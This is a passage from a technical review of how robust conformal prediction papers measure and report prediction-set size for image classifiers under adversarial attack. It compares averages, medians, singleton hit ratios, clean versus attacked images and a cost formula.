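A set of 59 labels rules out 941 others, but it may still be of little use to someone who needs to know what is in the picture. RAPS sets on clean ImageNet images averaged 2 labels, though with a more accurate network and no protection against attacks. Reporting the robust set size next to the ordinary size on clean images would show how much the protection enlarges the sets, which the ratio to the 1,000 possible labels doesn't show.

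### Size as a share of the label list

Another way to present set size is to divide it by the number of classes. These are the best RSCP+ results in Yan and colleagues' main tables:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 2.294 | 18.30 | 59.12 |
| Share of all labels | 23% | 18% | 6% |
| Share if every set had one label | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

ImageNet has the best result when set size is measured as a share of all labels, and the worst when it is measured as a number of labels. The last row helps explain why. A perfect classifier would have a share of 10% on CIFAR-10, so 23% is a little over twice the ideal, while 6% on ImageNet is 59 times the ideal.

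The share of labels in a set shows how much of the list a method has ruled out, so nearly full sets are easy to spot. It doesn't adjust for how hard the labels are to rule out. Under PGD, Liu and colleagues' TRADES network returned 17.4% of the labels on Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, and 26.1% on CUB-200, which has 200 bird species. Many birds look alike, so the network kept a larger share of a shorter list. Shares and label counts always rank two methods the same way when both are tested on the same dataset.

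### What an average hides

Two methods can have nearly the same average set size even if one gives a definite answer for most images and the other never does. Suppose one method returns a single label for 90% of ImageNet images and all 1,000 labels for the other 10%. Its average set size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, about the same as that of a method that returns 101 labels for every image.

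The full sets also help the first method reach its coverage target. They always contain the true label, so they add 10 percentage points of coverage. To reach 90% overall, the single-label sets, which make up the other 90% of sets, need to contain the true label only 88.9% of the time (80/90). If half of the sets were full, the single-label sets would need to contain it only 80% of the time.

Also reporting the median size, the share of sets with one label and the share with every label would show the difference. The median is 1 for the first method and about 101 for the second, but it isn't enough alone, because the first method's median would still be 1 if its full sets had only 20 labels. The two shares show how often a method gives a definite answer and how often it rules out no labels.

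Empty sets can also make an average set size look better than it is. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn about this in the paper that introduced CAS and suggest averaging over only the non-empty sets, though they found almost no empty sets in their tests. At 90% coverage, no more than 10% of sets can be empty, so replacing each empty set with the model's top label would add at most 0.1 labels to the average. That is negligible on ImageNet but larger than some differences between training methods on CIFAR-10.

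They also report more about the distribution of set sizes than the other main papers do. Their charts show the spread of sizes on CIFAR-10 and the proportions of empty, single-label and larger sets at radii of 0, 0.12 and 0.25. Another chart shows the share of images whose set contains only the correct label. They call this the *singleton hit ratio*, and it is more informative than the share of single-label sets because it excludes sets whose only label is wrong. They don't list the share of full sets separately.

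Yan and colleagues' standard deviations measure variation between random splits, not between images. Liu and colleagues include box plots, which show medians, for four training methods, but they don't specify whether the boxes cover images or runs.

### Clean images and attacked images

Experimenters can measure set size on clean or attacked test images, and the main papers differ in which they use:

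| Source | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues, RSCP | in the supplement | main results |
| Yan and colleagues, RSCP | – | yes |
| Yan and colleagues, RSCP+ | not specified | not specified |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, CAS | yes | yes, on CIFAR-10 |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, BinCP | not specified | not specified |
| Liu and colleagues, AT-UR | yes | yes, with AutoAttack and PGD |

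Sometimes even a single paper is inconsistent about whether its set sizes come from clean or attacked images. Yan and colleagues define the growth in set size caused by raising the threshold as an average over clean images. But the sizes they use to illustrate it, 2.108 labels without PTT and 1.779 with it, are the same as those in their table for attacked images.

For a certified method, set size may differ little between clean and attacked images. In the CAS paper, the sets for both RSCP and CAS were only slightly larger on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. The raised threshold applies to every image, because the defender can't tell which ones an attacker has changed.

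Protection therefore makes the prediction sets larger on all images, including those that are never attacked. If one image in a hundred is attacked, the average size is 0.99 times the clean size plus 0.01 times the attacked size. Even if attacks doubled the size of the sets, the average would rise by only 1%. The size on clean images is thus the better guide to everyday use, while the size on attacked images shows how informative the sets remain under attack.

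Adversarial training has a similar drawback. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, prediction sets for clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 1.62 labels with standard adversarial training and 1.03 without it. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 6.19 with it and 2.39 without it. Part of this increase comes from the excess coverage described above.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose measuring the largest certified radius at which the robust sets for clean images are no larger than ordinary ones. CAS reached a larger radius than RSCP on CIFAR-10.

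For ordinary conformal prediction, set size on attacked images can be misleading, because a set that shrinks to one wrong label looks like an improvement in a table that lists only attacked sizes.

### When a smaller set is useful

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite a 2024 study by Cresswell and colleagues as showing that people decide faster and more accurately with prediction sets. The experiments on AT-UR, RSCP+, CAS and BinCP measure the sets, not the decisions people make with them, so they can't show whether a reduction from 14 labels to 12 helps people decide.

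The value of a smaller set depends on how the set is used. Some systems act automatically on a single label and pass everything else to a person. In such a system, a person still has to review the case if the set shrinks from 59 labels to 40, but not if it shrinks from 2 to 1. The singleton hit ratio is therefore more useful here than the average set size. The number of wrong single-label sets also matters, because the system would act on them without a human check.

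A person choosing from a shortlist can use a set of three or four labels but probably not one of 40, so the useful measure is the share of sets short enough to read. The order of the labels matters too, and a method that shrinks the sets can make the top label less reliable. AT-Beta lowered top-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 50.17% to 47.50%. That accuracy matters to someone who checks the top label first, although Liu and colleagues consider accuracy irrelevant when the output is a set.

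The number of labels also doesn't reflect what they mean. A set of 40 dog breeds is enough for a driver-assistance system that brakes for any animal, but a set containing only "dog" and "plastic bag" may not be.

Average size is the right measure when every label costs the same to check, for example when each one requires a separate laboratory test. Let c be the cost of checking one label and M the cost of a set that omits the true one. The expected cost per image is

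c · (average set size) + M · (1 − coverage)

This formula can compare methods with different coverage. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, AT-Beta's sets average 2.68 fewer labels than AT's but omit the true label for an extra 0.75% of images. At these thresholds, AT-Beta is the better choice if M, the penalty for a missed label, is less than 2.68/0.0075, or about 357, times c. If M is larger than that, AT is better.
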